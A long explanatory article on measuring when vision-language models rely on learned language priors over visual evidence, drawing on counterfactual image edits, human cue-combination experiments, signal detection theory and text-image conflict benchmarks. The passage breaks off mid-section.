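# Measuring when vision-language models trust their language priors over visual evidence

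## What is a language prior, and when is an answer grounded in the image?

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use these models to caption photographs, read charts and inspect medical scans. When someone asks a model about a picture, the answer can come from the picture or from what the model learned in training to expect. Researchers call this learned expectation a language prior. For roughly ten years, they have tried to measure how much answers depend on it, especially when the picture contradicts it.

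The standard example is counting an animal's legs. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, generated pictures of well-known animals, had an image editor add one leg to each, and asked models "How many legs does this animal have?" Models often answer "four" when shown a five-legged dog. Newer models still make the mistake. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *BaseRSI*, gave the open model Qwen3.8-27B a five-legged wolf from this collection, and it answered "four" in all ten runs. In one run, the model described the picture in its written reasoning as "a normal walking dog/canine". Four commercial models gave the same answer in 18 of 21 runs combined.

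### How a model arrives at "four"

Most current vision-language models connect a vision encoder, a projector and a language model in sequence, according to *LRCP* (2026), a paper on running them more efficiently. The encoder divides the image into small squares, called patches, and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the patch shows and something of its surroundings. The projector converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The converted vectors, called image tokens, go into the language model's input alongside the tokens of the question. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the language model in the Qwen 2.5 VL models as receiving a patch vector the same way it receives the vector of any word.

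An image loses a good deal of detail before it reaches the language model. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the figures for Gemma 3, an open model from Google. Its encoder cuts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, making a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 patches. Averaging neighbouring patches shrinks the grid to 16 by 16, so the language model receives 256 image tokens. Each token covers a square of 56 by 56 pixels, and a dog's leg in a wide shot can easily be thinner than that.

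The language model then does what language models always do: it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

P(answer | image, question) = P(token 1 | image, question) × P(token 2 | image, question, token 1) × …

Vo's textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) gives the same formula for a text-only model, without the image to the right of the bar. For a one-word answer such as "four", the formula has a single factor, so the reply is the word with the highest probability. The formula doesn't require the image tokens to have much effect on that probability, and the words "legs" and "dog" can make "four" likely by themselves.

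They do so because developers usually build these systems from a language model already trained on text. The language part of Qwen 2.5 VL began as the text-only model Qwen 2.5, and the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes its successor, Qwen3-VL, as built on the Qwen3 language models. The part that produces the answer had therefore learned from an enormous amount of text before it received any image tokens. Text training rewards correct guesses about the next word, and texts that mention how many legs a dog has mostly give the number as four. Later training on pictures with captions or questions does little to undo this. Almost every photographed dog has four legs, so a model that recognises the dog and recalls the number is almost as accurate as one that counts, and counting is harder to learn.

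Vo and colleagues point out that some developers train models on both text and images from the start, rather than beginning with text alone. The same regularity then appears in both kinds of data, and whether the expectation about dogs comes from sentences or photographs is still disputed.

### Prior answers and grounded answers

Authors define the term differently depending on their side in that dispute. *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding* (Long, Oh and colleagues, 2025) defines a language prior as statistical patterns memorised from text, and gives the example of a model that answers "yellow" when the banana in the picture is green. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "textual priors" and includes the phrasing of the question as well as memorised knowledge. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun,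 Tu and colleagues, 2026) discusses language and category priors together. It is safest to define a language prior without taking a side on its origin, as an expectation about the answer that the model learned in training and has before it uses the image.

The prior answer is the one the language prior favours, such as "four" when the question is how many legs a dog has. The grounded answer is the one the image supports, which is "five" if the dog in the picture has five legs. For an ordinary dog, both answers are "four". Neither term describes how the model reached its answer.

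In symbols, the contrast is between P(answer | question) and P(answer | image, question). Suppose a model is asked "How many legs does this dog have?" (the numbers here are invented). Without an image, it gives "four" a probability of 0.97 and "five" 0.005, odds of about 194 to 1. With the picture of the five-legged dog, it gives "four" 0.60 and "five" 0.35, odds of less than 2 to 1. The image has cut the odds by a factor of more than a hundred, but the model still prints "four". Anyone who records only the printed answer will wrongly conclude that the image had no effect.

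Having a prior is no fault in itself. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an answer given the picture should be proportional to its prior probability times the probability of such a picture if that answer were true:

P(answer | image, question) ∝ P(image | answer, question) × P(answer | question)

If the photograph is dark and the animal's legs are blurred, the model should rely on its language prior, and "four" is a sensible answer. People worry about language priors when a fifth leg is plainly visible and the model still answers "four".

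A grounded answer has to depend on the part of the image that the question is about. Comparing P(answer | question) with P(answer | image, question) shows only whether the answer depends on the image at all. For example, Vo and colleagues asked "How many legs does this animal have?" about a picture of a five-legged dog. Without the picture, a model can only spread probability over two, four, six and so on, because the question doesn't name the animal. With the picture, it shifts nearly all of that probability to "four". The image has changed the model's answer a lot, but nobody would say that the model counted the legs. It recognized a dog and gave the number of legs it had learned in training that dogs have. Zhang and colleagues recorded a model reasoning this way about a three-legged bird: "The animal is a bird (rhea), which has two legs."

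### Changing the picture to test the answer

Counterfactual dependence expresses that requirement: what would the answer have been if the picture had been different? An answer is input-faithful if it changes whenever the relevant part of the image changes, in the way that the change calls for, and stays put when only irrelevant parts change. Add a leg to the dog and the count should go up by one. Repaint the fence behind it and the count should stay where it was. The model that recognises a dog and recalls "four" passes the fence test perfectly and fails the leg test, which is why a tester needs both. (Some questions need no image at all. Long and colleagues call these vision-independent, and for them the right answer is the same whatever the picture shows.)

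In *Towards Causal VQA*, Agarwal, Shetty and Fritz (2019) created two sets of edited photographs, one for each half of this idea. They used software to erase objects and fill in the background. In the first set, they erased something that neither the question nor the answer mentioned, such as a person when the question was about the colour of a surfboard, so the answer should not have changed. In the second, they erased one of the objects that the question asked the model to count, so the answer should have dropped by exactly one.

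The three models tested, all small by present standards, changed their answers on 6.5% to 17.9% of the irrelevant edits. Some of these changes corrected a wrong answer, and the weakest model made such corrections on 6.9% of the edits. If the erased object had played no part in the answer and the edit had only disturbed the model at random, the model would have switched to the right answer, out of 3,000 possible ones, in about 0.013% of cases. The models' answers had evidently depended on objects that were irrelevant to the question.

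The models were inconsistent on more than three-quarters of the counting edits. That figure is harder to interpret because none of them counted correctly on more than half of the original photographs. A model that cannot count will break the n to n − 1 pattern even if it has no expectation about the number. Painted-over regions can also confuse a model by themselves, though all three human checkers accepted the original answer for 91% of a sample of the irrelevant edits.

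### What a right or a wrong answer can show

Whether the prior agrees with the picture, and whether the answer is right, make four combinations.

| | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Prior agrees with the image** (ordinary dog, four legs) | "Four": counting gives this answer and so does recall | "Three" or "five": the expectation about dogs did not win here; a misread picture is likelier |
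| **Prior conflicts with the image** (edited dog, five legs) | "Five": recall of ordinary dogs does not give this answer | "Four": recall gives this answer, and so can a view too coarse to show the fifth leg. "Six": a miscount |

Nearly all everyday use and conventional testing falls in the top left cell. We can't tell from a right answer there whether the model used the legs in the picture. Five leading models of 2025 correctly answered all of Vo and colleagues' questions about unedited pictures, but got most of the questions about edited ones wrong. A model that always recalls the usual number and never counts would score 99% on a test where one picture in a hundred breaks the usual pattern, and 100% if none does. Singla and colleagues make the same complaint about accuracy in general, that a high score combines answers the model read from the picture with answers it already had.

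The bottom left cell is the informative one, but a single "five" may be luck, and random guessing on a yes-or-no question is right half the time. A model could also answer "five" because it has learned that researchers often test models with images of dogs with extra legs.

A wrong answer does not always come from a language prior. If a model says the five-legged dog has six legs, for example, no expectation about dogs explains the error. Sun and colleagues therefore label each response as correct, biased (it matches the prior answer) or other. They also show each model the original, unedited picture to check that it can answer the question when nothing is odd. These steps rule out many errors that a prior did not cause, but they do not establish why a model answers "four", since it could reach that answer in more than one way.

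### Stored expectations, prompt text and weak vision

An answer that contradicts the picture can have three causes, and they call for different remedies. Authors often write as if the cause were always a language prior.

A stored expectation is held in the model's weights, the numbers set by training, and comes into play however the question is worded. Text in the prompt can mislead even a model that has no expectation of its own, as when a user attaches the wrong caption to a photograph. The two are easily mixed, as in the question "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", which gives the model a number just before it answers. Vo and colleagues criticised earlier tests for writing the misleading claim into the question, because a wrong answer could then come from either the wording or the stored knowledge. They phrased their own counting questions neutrally. Sun and colleagues deliberately mention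 the usual fact before asking about the picture in their main setting, so their error rates measure the combined effect of the stored expectation and the prompt. That is a reasonable stress test, but the rates are not directly comparable with those from neutral questions.

The third cause is weak vision, where the image tokens do not carry the detail or the model cannot make it out. Two of Zhang and colleagues' cases distinguish weak vision from a stored expectation. Qwen3.8-27B read the five-legged wolf through 84 image tokens, 36 of them on the legs. When the researchers altered the model to read the same picture through 2,124 tokens, it answered five in all five runs. They then made the same alteration for a photograph of a car whose Audi badge had five rings instead of four. This raised the tokens on the badge from 21 to 84, but the model still answered four in all five runs. In its reasoning,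 it named the brand before it counted the rings.

The answer about the badge did change after a different kind of alteration, which wrote into the weights a procedure for counting items one at a time and disregarding the usual number. With that alteration alone, at the original coarse view, two of three runs gave five, so the fifth ring was probably legible from the start. This is uncertain because three runs are very few, and because a procedure for disregarding the usual number makes every other number more likely. With both alterations in place, one of seven runs gave six.

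Even the wolf error did not come from weak vision alone. A blurred view of the legs could also have led the model to answer "three" or "six" now and then, but it answered "four" ten times in a row. The coarse view left the number of legs unclear, and the model fell back on the number it expected, roughly as it should under Bayes' rule. A better view corrected the answer for that picture, but an observer who had only the ten wrong answers could not have known that it would.

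### How the problem came to light

Concern about language priors predates current vision-language models. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) proposed the task of visual question answering and released about 760,000 questions on about 250,000 images. Models soon scored well on this dataset. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) then measured how often the answer could be guessed from the question's wording. "Tennis" was right for 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those that began "How many". For questions that began "Do you see a", a program that always answered "yes", without using the image or the rest of the question, scored 87%. The question writers could see the images, so they rarely asked about an object, such as a clock tower, unless the image contained one.

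A model that received only the questions scored 48.2% on this dataset, and the best model with access to the images scored 60.4%. These scores don't show that four fifths of the better model's success came from guessing, because it may have used the image on many of the questions that can be guessed correctly without it. This is the case in the top left cell of the table, and more scoring on the same questions can't show whether the model used the image or guessed.

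Goyal and colleagues needed P(answer | question) to be uncertain for each question. Making all answers equally common overall would not achieve this, since the answer to "Is there a clock" would still nearly always be yes. So they showed workers a picture with its question, along with the 24 most similar pictures, and asked them to pick one for which the same question made sense but had a different answer. A model that ignores the image must get at least one picture in each pair wrong. One well-regarded model of the day, trained on the original data, gave the same answer to both pictures in 59.9% of the pairs and got both right in 13.5%. Weak vision may explain some of these errors, because the pictures in each pair were hard for an image-recognition network to tell apart.

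Balanced pairs weakened the link between a question's wording and its answer but didn't remove it. The remaining link was the same in the training and test questions, so a model could still score better by learning it. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) made the link differ between the two sets. It pooled the questions, grouped them by opening words and answer, and assigned each whole group to either training or testing. In the resulting dataset, VQA-CP (for "changing priors"), the most common answer to "what sport" was "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test, while the kind of photograph stayed the same. With this new split, the accuracy of the model that won the 2016 visual question answering challenge fell from 61.0% to 34.4% on the first version of the dataset and from 59.7% to 36.3% on the balanced version.

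The drop shows that these models relied on the frequencies in their training questions, but it probably overstates how far they ignored the pictures. Because whole groups moved together, a test question often required an answer that the model had never seen given to that type of question. A model can get such a question wrong even if it has recognised the skis.

Neither method works well for today's models. Nobody can regroup the web-scale text and images used to train a current model so that dogs have four legs in training and five in the test. The search for balancing pictures failed for 22% of the questions, partly because of a lack of suitable photographs, such as ones of bananas that aren't yellow. Expectations that always hold in ordinary photographs are likely to be the strongest, and researchers had to start making their own pictures to test them.

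## How do psychologists find out which cue a perceiver trusts?

Perception psychologists faced the same difficulty decades earlier. When a person looks at a cup while holding it, sight and touch indicate the same size, so a correct judgment doesn't show which sense the person relied on. Experimenters got around this by making the senses disagree. They call any piece of information about the thing being judged a "cue", and a test in which two cues point to different answers a "cue conflict".

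### Sight against touch

*Touch dominates haptic estimates of discordant visual-haptic size* (Hershberger and Misceo, 1996) describes a 1964 experiment by Rock and Victor. People grasped a 25 mm plastic square from below, through a silk cloth, while looking at it through a lens that made it seem much smaller. They noticed nothing odd, and when they later picked a match by touch from a set of hidden squares, their choices averaged 16.2 mm. People who had only looked through the lens put the width at 15.8 mm. When another lens made a square look like a rectangle, the judged shape also followed vision almost completely. Psychologists called this reliance on vision "visual capture."

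It turned out to depend on the quality of the view. Heller blurred people's vision in a 1983 experiment on shape, and touch then prevailed. It also depended on what people thought they had to do. Rock and Victor's subjects may simply have ignored their hands and used the hidden squares to match what they remembered seeing. In 1966, Klein made this less likely by asking for several judgments in a row, so that people knew they would need the felt size. Klein scored each person with a ratio:

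capture = (D − H) / (V − H)

D is the estimate when sight and touch disagree, H is the estimate from touch alone, and V is the estimate from sight alone. A score of 1 means that the person relied entirely on vision, and 0 means that they relied entirely on touch. The 18-year-olds averaged 0.14.

Hershberger and Misceo used the shrinking lens again with 72 college students. Those who chose a match by touch gave answers close to the felt size, and those who chose by eye gave answers close to the seen size. This held even when they learned which kind of match to make only after they had finished examining the square. The students evidently had access to both sizes, and the form of the question determined which one they reported. If an experiment uses only one form of question, a finding that one sense dominates therefore reflects the question as well as the perceiver.

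### Weighting each cue by its reliability

If blur can make people rely on touch instead of vision, it is more useful to ask how much each cue counts, and whether it counts as much as it should, than to ask which sense dominates. Two vision scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this in 2002 with a raised bar about 55 mm high. Four people viewed the bar as a pattern of dots in a three-dimensional display, gripped it between finger and thumb using devices that simulated a solid object, or did both at once. The experimenters could make the visible bar less distinct by scattering its dots in depth.

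The prediction they tested comes from statistics. Suppose that each sense gives an estimate of the height that is right on average but varies from one occasion to the next, with variance σ². If the errors of the two senses are independent and normally distributed, the most precise combined estimate is a weighted average:

combined estimate = w_V × (seen height) + w_H × (felt height)

w_V = (1/σ_V²) / (1/σ_V² + 1/σ_H²)

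w_H = (1/σ_H²) / (1/σ_V² + 1/σ_H²)

Each weight is the inverse of that cue's variance divided by the sum of the inverse variances. The inverse variance is the cue's reliability.

To find the variances, the experimenters first tested each sense alone. In every trial, a person compared two bars, one after the other, and said which was taller. One bar was always 55 mm high and the other varied. Plotting how often people called the varying bar taller against its height gives an S-shaped psychometric curve, which rises from near 0% for bars that are obviously shorter to near 100% for bars that are obviously taller. The curve crosses 50% at the point of subjective equality, the height at which the two bars seem equally tall. A steeper curve means more precise judgments. The experimenters defined the threshold as the extra height needed for people to answer "taller" 84% of the time.

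For touch, the threshold was about 4.7 mm. For vision, it was 2.2 mm with a clean display and 11 mm with the noisiest one. Thresholds are proportional to standard deviations, so they can take the place of σ in the formula:

- Clean display: w_V = (1/2.2²) / (1/2.2² + 1/4.7²) = 0.207 / (0.207 + 0.045) = 0.82
- Noisiest display: w_V = (1/11²) / (1/11² + 1/4.7²) = 0.0083 / (0.0083 + 0.045) = 0.15

Suppose the bar looks 58 mm high and feels 52 mm high. With the clean display, a person who combines the cues optimally should judge it to be 0.82 × 58 + 0.18 × 52 = 56.9 mm. With the noisiest display, the judgment should be 52.9 mm. The experimenters introduced conflicts of up to 6 mm, which none of the four participants noticed, and measured where the switching point moved. The visual weight can be calculated from the switching point, so a point of 56.9 mm gives a weight of (56.9 − 52) / (58 − 52)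 = 0.82. The observed weights were close to the predicted ones at all four noise levels, although the predictions used only the single-sense data.

Visual capture then occurs when vision is much more reliable than touch, so that vision's weight is close to one. The same person can show visual capture with a good view and have touch dominate with a bad one, while using the same rule to combine the senses.

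The average answer alone can't distinguish combining two senses from switching between them. A person who went entirely by sight on 82% of trials and entirely by touch on the rest would also average 56.9 mm. The difference appears in the spread of the answers. Combining the senses makes judgments more precise than either sense could alone, because the combined variance, σ_V²σ_H² / (σ_V² + σ_H²), is always smaller than both individual variances. Switching has no such benefit. In the Berkeley experiment, thresholds fell when people used both senses, by about as much as the formula predicted.

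### Blurred lights and displaced sounds

A ventriloquist's voice seems to come from the dummy because the dummy's mouth is moving. In *The Ventriloquist Effect Results from Near-Optimal Bimodal Integration*, Alais and Burr (2004) tested whether reliability explains this too. They flashed blobs of light on a screen, played clicks that seemed to come from somewhere nearby, and asked people which of two presentations was further to the left. People could locate the sharpest blob to within about 1°, the click to within about 6° and the most blurred blob to within about 20°. These figures give vision a weight of 0.97 for the sharpest blob and 0.08 for the most blurred one.

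People's judgments followed this pattern. A sharp blob shifted the apparent position of the click towards it, while a very blurred blob seemed to be where the click was. With intermediate blur, people placed the event near the average of the two positions. Alais and Burr also measured precision in six people, using blobs about as hard to locate as the click. Thresholds with both cues were lower than the average single-cue threshold by a factor of 1.425, close to the predicted 1.414, though individual results were noisier than that agreement suggests.

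Human perception doesn't always fit the formula. In *Bayesian integration of visual and auditory signals for spatial localization*, Battaglia, Jacobs and Aslin (2003) ran a similar experiment with ten people. The visible object was 1.5° to the left of centre and the sound 1.5° to the right. As the experimenters added noise to the picture, people relied on it less, as the formula predicts, but they consistently gave vision more weight than its measured reliability justified. To fit the data, Battaglia and colleagues added to the model a built-in assumption that vision is precise, which set the variability of the visual estimates lower than the single-sense trials had shown.

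Battaglia and colleagues fitted that assumption to the same data it explained, and they wanted a test on new data. Alais and Burr suspected that the extra reliance on vision came from the experiment's design. The picture was always on the left and the sound always on the right, so people could have gradually adjusted to a constant mismatch. Alais and Burr's own subjects had practised extensively with the sounds and were told to imagine a ball hitting the screen, which may have encouraged them to use hearing, a sense they would normally neglect. In a later review, Alais and Burr (2019) call reliability weighting an excellent model once the senses are calibrated to each other. Whatever caused the extra reliance on vision, Battaglia's result shows that a perceiver can rely less on vision as the picture blurs and still rely on it too much at every level of blur.

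### When expectation should decide

The Berkeley formula assumes that people have no expectation about the bar's height before they see or touch it. If they do have one, it becomes a third source in the calculation. For a quantity such as height, an expectation with its own average and variance is weighted in the same way as sight and touch, and the three weights still add up to one. The firmer the expectation, the smaller its variance and the larger its weight.

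People tend to assume that light comes from above, which determines whether a shaded disc looks like a bump or a hollow. *Visual Effects of Haptic Feedback Are Large but Local* describes an earlier experiment in which feeling the objects changed this assumption, and with it the proportion of discs people saw as bumps. The assumption is useful because it is usually true and because a picture alone may not contain enough information to distinguish a bump from a hollow.

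For a choice between two answers, such as four legs or five, the calculation is simpler in log-odds. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two answers. At zero the answers are equally likely. Bayes' rule then becomes an addition:

log-odds after the picture = log-odds before the picture + log of [P(picture | four legs) / P(picture | five legs)]

As an invented example, suppose that four legs are 10,000 times as likely as five for dogs in general, so the base-10 log-odds in favour of four start at +4. A blurred photograph seems to show a fifth leg, which could be a shadow or another dog's leg. If such a photograph is 20 times as likely with a five-legged dog as with a four-legged one, it subtracts 1.3 from the log-odds. That leaves +2.7, or about 500 to 1 in favour of four, so "four" is still the right answer to give even though the photograph favoured five.

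A sharp photograph showing every leg joined to the body might be a million times as likely if the dog has five legs as if it has four. This subtracts 6 from the base-10 log odds, leaving −2, or 100 to 1 in favour of five. The perceiver should now answer "five", even though the expectation of four is as strong as before. A perceiver who still answers "four" is either giving the expectation too much weight or missing information in the photograph.

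This makes blurred pictures a bad test of whether someone relies too much on expectation. A picture that looks sharp to a person can also be coarse for a vision-language model, as the five-legged wolf was for Qwen3.8-27B. Tests made of edited pictures also change what the perceiver should expect. If half of the dogs in a test have five legs, the right starting point is log-odds of zero, and even the blurred photograph should lead to "five" at odds of 20 to 1. A perceiver who doesn't know that the pictures are unusual will apply a good expectation about ordinary dogs and get the answer wrong.

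### Telling poor sight from reluctance

People can also fail to report something because they are reluctant to say they saw it, or report it because they are too ready to say so. Psychologists had found that touching a pattern seemed to affect what people saw when each eye received a different image, but people may just have become readier to report the pattern they were touching. *Touch Influences Visual Perception* (2013) therefore had people choose between two intervals, so that a general readiness to give one answer would not help them.

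Signal detection theory separates the two explanations with arithmetic. Imagine a set of dog pictures, some edited to add a leg, and the question "Is there an extra leg?" The hit rate H is the share of edited pictures that get a "yes". The false alarm rate F is the share of ordinary pictures that get a "yes". The function z turns a share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Then:

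sensitivity: d' = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Sensitivity measures how well the perceiver tells the two kinds of picture apart, and a score of zero means it can't tell them apart at all. The criterion measures how willing the perceiver is to say "yes", and a positive value means it is reluctant to. Three invented observers show why a tester needs both numbers.

| Observer | Hits | False alarms | d' | c |
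|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Reluctant | 50% | 2.3% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The reluctant observer and the guesser miss the same number of extra legs. But the reluctant observer tells the pictures apart as well as the neutral one does, and would miss fewer extra legs just by saying "yes" more readily. The guesser can't see the difference, and being more or less willing to say "yes" wouldn't change that. A test that uses only edited pictures can't measure the false alarm rate, so it can't distinguish the two.

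An expectation should affect the criterion. Under the usual assumptions, an observer makes the fewest mistakes by setting c to the natural logarithm of the odds against an extra leg, divided by d'. If those odds are 10 to 1 and d' is 2, the best criterion is 2.3 / 2 = 1.15, and the observer will report about 44% of the extra legs. If blur reduces d' to 0.5, the best criterion rises to 4.6, and the observer should report fewer than one extra leg in 100,000. Someone with poor eyesight who almost always answers from expectation may therefore be behaving sensibly.

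The criterion c measures reluctance but doesn't identify its cause. One person might take the fifth leg for a shadow while another sees the leg clearly but decides that the picture must be a trick, and both can have the same c. The formulas also assume that evidence varies equally for both kinds of picture. In addition, z is infinite for a rate of exactly 0% or 100%, which a model can easily produce by repeating the same answer.

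### Shape against texture in neural networks

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) applied cue conflict to image classifiers. The study tested four convolutional neural networks, the standard image recognition systems of the 2010s, trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The researchers used a style transfer program to combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, producing, for example, a cat with elephant skin. They used only shape and texture images that all four networks had classified correctly before mixing, to make sure that the networks could recognise both. The networks and human volunteers then assigned each of 1,280 such pictures to one of 16 categories. People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and were given the neutral instruction to click on the object they saw.

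Of the human answers that matched one of the two objects, 95.9% matched the shape. The share was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Geirhos and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 on photographs redrawn in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture useless for telling objects apart. Its shape share rose from 22% to 81%, so the network's design had not forced it to use texture. Texture had been enough to classify the original photographs, much as recalling "four" is enough to say how many legs an ordinary dog has.

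Later work has weakened the conclusion about texture. The Berkeley experimenters measured how reliable each cue was in the display they used, whereas Geirhos and colleagues checked the shape and texture images before combining them, and combining them can make a cue unrecognisable. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of a keyboard filled with elephant texture that can't be recognised as a keyboard. They asked 88 people to identify shapes and textures in such images. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, people reached 0.73 for shapes and only 0.29 for textures. If people can barely make out the texture, reliability weighting predicts that they will strongly prefer shape, so this preference may be little evidence of a special human attachment to shape.

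The scoring is also a problem. The shape share is the number of shape answers divided by the total number of shape and texture answers. Kim and colleagues note that a network that gets the shape right 8% of the time and the texture 2% of the time has the same share, 80%, as one that scores 80% and 20%. Limiting the permitted answers also changes the result. When ImageNet-trained convolutional networks could choose from all their categories, they named the shape in 4% of the conflict images and the texture in 21%. With the usual short list, they named the shape in 20% and the texture in 30%. Calculated from those averages, the shape share rises from 16% to 40% for the same networks and pictures.

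*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) found that erasing the misleading texture from the background raised the shape score, even though the object's shape had not changed. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppressed shape, texture or colour in turn, without putting cues in conflict, and measured how much performance fell. By this test, the networks relied mostly on local shape, meaning small-scale outlines and parts, and had no inherent preference for texture. Kim and colleagues object that this method also ends in a ratio. Their replacement test uses separate, clearly recognisable images of shapes and textures and scores each cue by how high the right answer ranks among all the network's categories. This measures how well a network can use each cue, but not which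 one it favours when they conflict.

### The same test with a question attached

*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) tested vision-language models on the original conflict pictures. When the models chose from a lettered list of categories, their shape shares ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%. A typical ImageNet classifier had scored 22%, and CLIP, a vision encoder trained on captioned pictures and used in many of these models, scored about 60%. Asking for a short description instead of a choice made little difference on average. The models tested, such as GPT-4V and LLaVA-NeXT, are now several generations old.

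The wording of a prompt can change how often a model answers by shape or by texture. Gavrikov and colleagues asked models to identify one or the other, and used a language model to search for more effective prompts. For one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, the shape share ranged from 49% to 72% depending on the prompt, while the proportion of answers that matched either object hardly changed. The search used the same pictures as the final measurement, so these prompts might have less effect on new ones. Instructions shift people's answers by a similar amount. When Geirhos and colleagues told volunteers to ignore the shape and name the texture, the human shape share fell from 96% to about 70%. A measurement of which cue a perceiver trusts should therefore be reported with the question that produced it, as with the students who chose squares by touch or by eye.

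Gavrikov and colleagues also examined the answer probabilities of three models and found that nearly all the probability went to one option. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the two likeliest answers were the shape and the texture in only 17.7% of cases, so the losing cue usually didn't come second. This looks more like capture than like the averaging found in people. The comparison is loose, though, because a person can average two heights and judge a bar to be 56.9 mm high, but can't average the categories "elephant" and "bottle". In addition, strong evidence for one category should produce a probability near one.

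Learning from language may have made these models rely more on shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that vision encoders trained with language guidance rely more on shape and less on texture than standard ones. Its test uses similar conflict images, so the doubts about unequal cues may apply there too.

But shape and texture are both in the picture, so a model that calls the elephant-skinned cat an elephant has still used what it was shown. Testing a language prior requires a conflict between the picture and something outside it. It also requires measuring how reliable each source is before judging how much weight it gets, which the texture tests did not do. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) did this for six vision-language models and found that they gave the image average weights of 0.01 to 0.49, where an ideal observer would have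 given it 0.15 to 0.54.

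## What do models do when a text contradicts the picture?

Supplying text that contradicts a picture is a convenient way to study how models weigh an image against other information. For example, a tester shows a model a photograph of a green traffic light, adds a passage saying the light is red, and asks for the colour. The passage isn't a language prior, because the model didn't have it before the test. But the tester can rewrite, garble or remove it, which is hard to do with an expectation learned in training.

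### "Blind faith in text"

*Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao et al., 2025) tested ten models on 5,500 questions about photographs, documents, mathematical figures and web pages. For the first three, GPT-4o wrote two descriptions per question, one leading to the right answer and one to a wrong answer. For the web pages, the models had to name the brand each page belonged to, and the text was the page's HTML with another brand's name inserted to mislead them. Each text came with a warning that it might contain errors.

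The researchers also ran each question with the image alone and with the text alone, and kept the cases in which the two answers differed. They then counted which answer the model gave when it had both:

text preference ratio = text answers / (text answers + image answers)

These are the ratios, in per cent, for five of the models when the text was misleading:

| Model | Photographs | Documents | Mathematics | Web pages |
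|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 85.5 | 87.8 | 84.2 | 59.2 |
| Claude Haiku | 82.7 | 47.7 | 77.4 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 29.2 | 37.4 | 70.2 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4o | 27.1 | 18.0 | 49.0 | 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet | 9.6 | 3.2 | 29.1 | 1.0 |

Deng and colleagues' name for the pattern, "blind faith in text", fits some models better than others. When a misleading description came with the photographs, LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy fell from 79% to 29%, while Claude Sonnet's didn't fall at all. The name also obscures how much a single model can vary with the material. Claude Haiku followed the text in 6% of the web page conflicts and 83% of the photograph conflicts.

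The ratio leaves out answers that match neither source, so the text can lower a model's accuracy even when the ratio is low. Qwen2-VL-7B had a ratio of only 29% on the photographs, but its accuracy there fell from 86% to 51%.

Trusting a description is often sensible. Correct text raised LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy on the photographs from 79% to 92%. Deng and colleagues then trained this model further on 1,000 examples that included correct, misleading and irrelevant texts. Its accuracy rose from 29% to 71% with misleading text but fell to 88% with correct text. A little training can therefore greatly change how much a model relies on text.

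### Models that follow the picture

Every question in that study was about the image, so a model that ignored every description would have scored perfectly. The only fault the study could reveal was too much trust in text.

In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) paired pictures with false captions, such as a dog captioned "A photo of a cat", and asked four models to report either what the picture showed or what the caption said. Two models, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision, did much worse when asked about the caption, and mostly named the object in the picture instead. The researchers called this a "blind faith" in the image. Qwen2.5-VL handled both requests about equally well on most of the picture collections, but tended to give the caption's answer on two whose pictures are only 32 by 32 pixels.

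Difficulty also affects which source models follow. *Mixed Signals* (Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka, 2025) gave five models a mathematical object in two forms that disagreed, such as the plot of a polynomial and a formula with one root changed. The models mostly answered from the formula for polynomials of degree one, but relied increasingly on the plot from degree two upwards. When asked whether two points in a network were connected, most models used only the drawing once the network had 32 or more links. Across all tasks and models, the share of answers that matched the image minus the share that matched the text ranged from −74 to +57 percentage points.

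More recent models can strongly favour the image. *Beyond Text-Dominance* (Yan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models that accept text, images and sound on 1,000 examples in which all three disagreed. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the image's answer in 72% of cases and the text's in 7%. When only an image and a text conflicted, all ten models chose the image more often than the text. But the text in this test was just a sentence such as "the bird is squawking", and the models had to pick the option that best described what the example was "mainly about". Someone could pick the image's answer without doubting the sentence. In *Words or Vision*, the text described the picture, and the question had a right answer.

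### The less certain source tends to lose

Part of the disagreement disappears once a tester measures how sure the model is of each source. In *When Modalities Conflict*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built pictures and texts whose difficulty they could adjust separately. A picture might show one large red square, or a small, half-hidden one among other shapes. The text might call the square blue, or say it is the colour of a morpho butterfly's wings, so that the model has to work out the colour.

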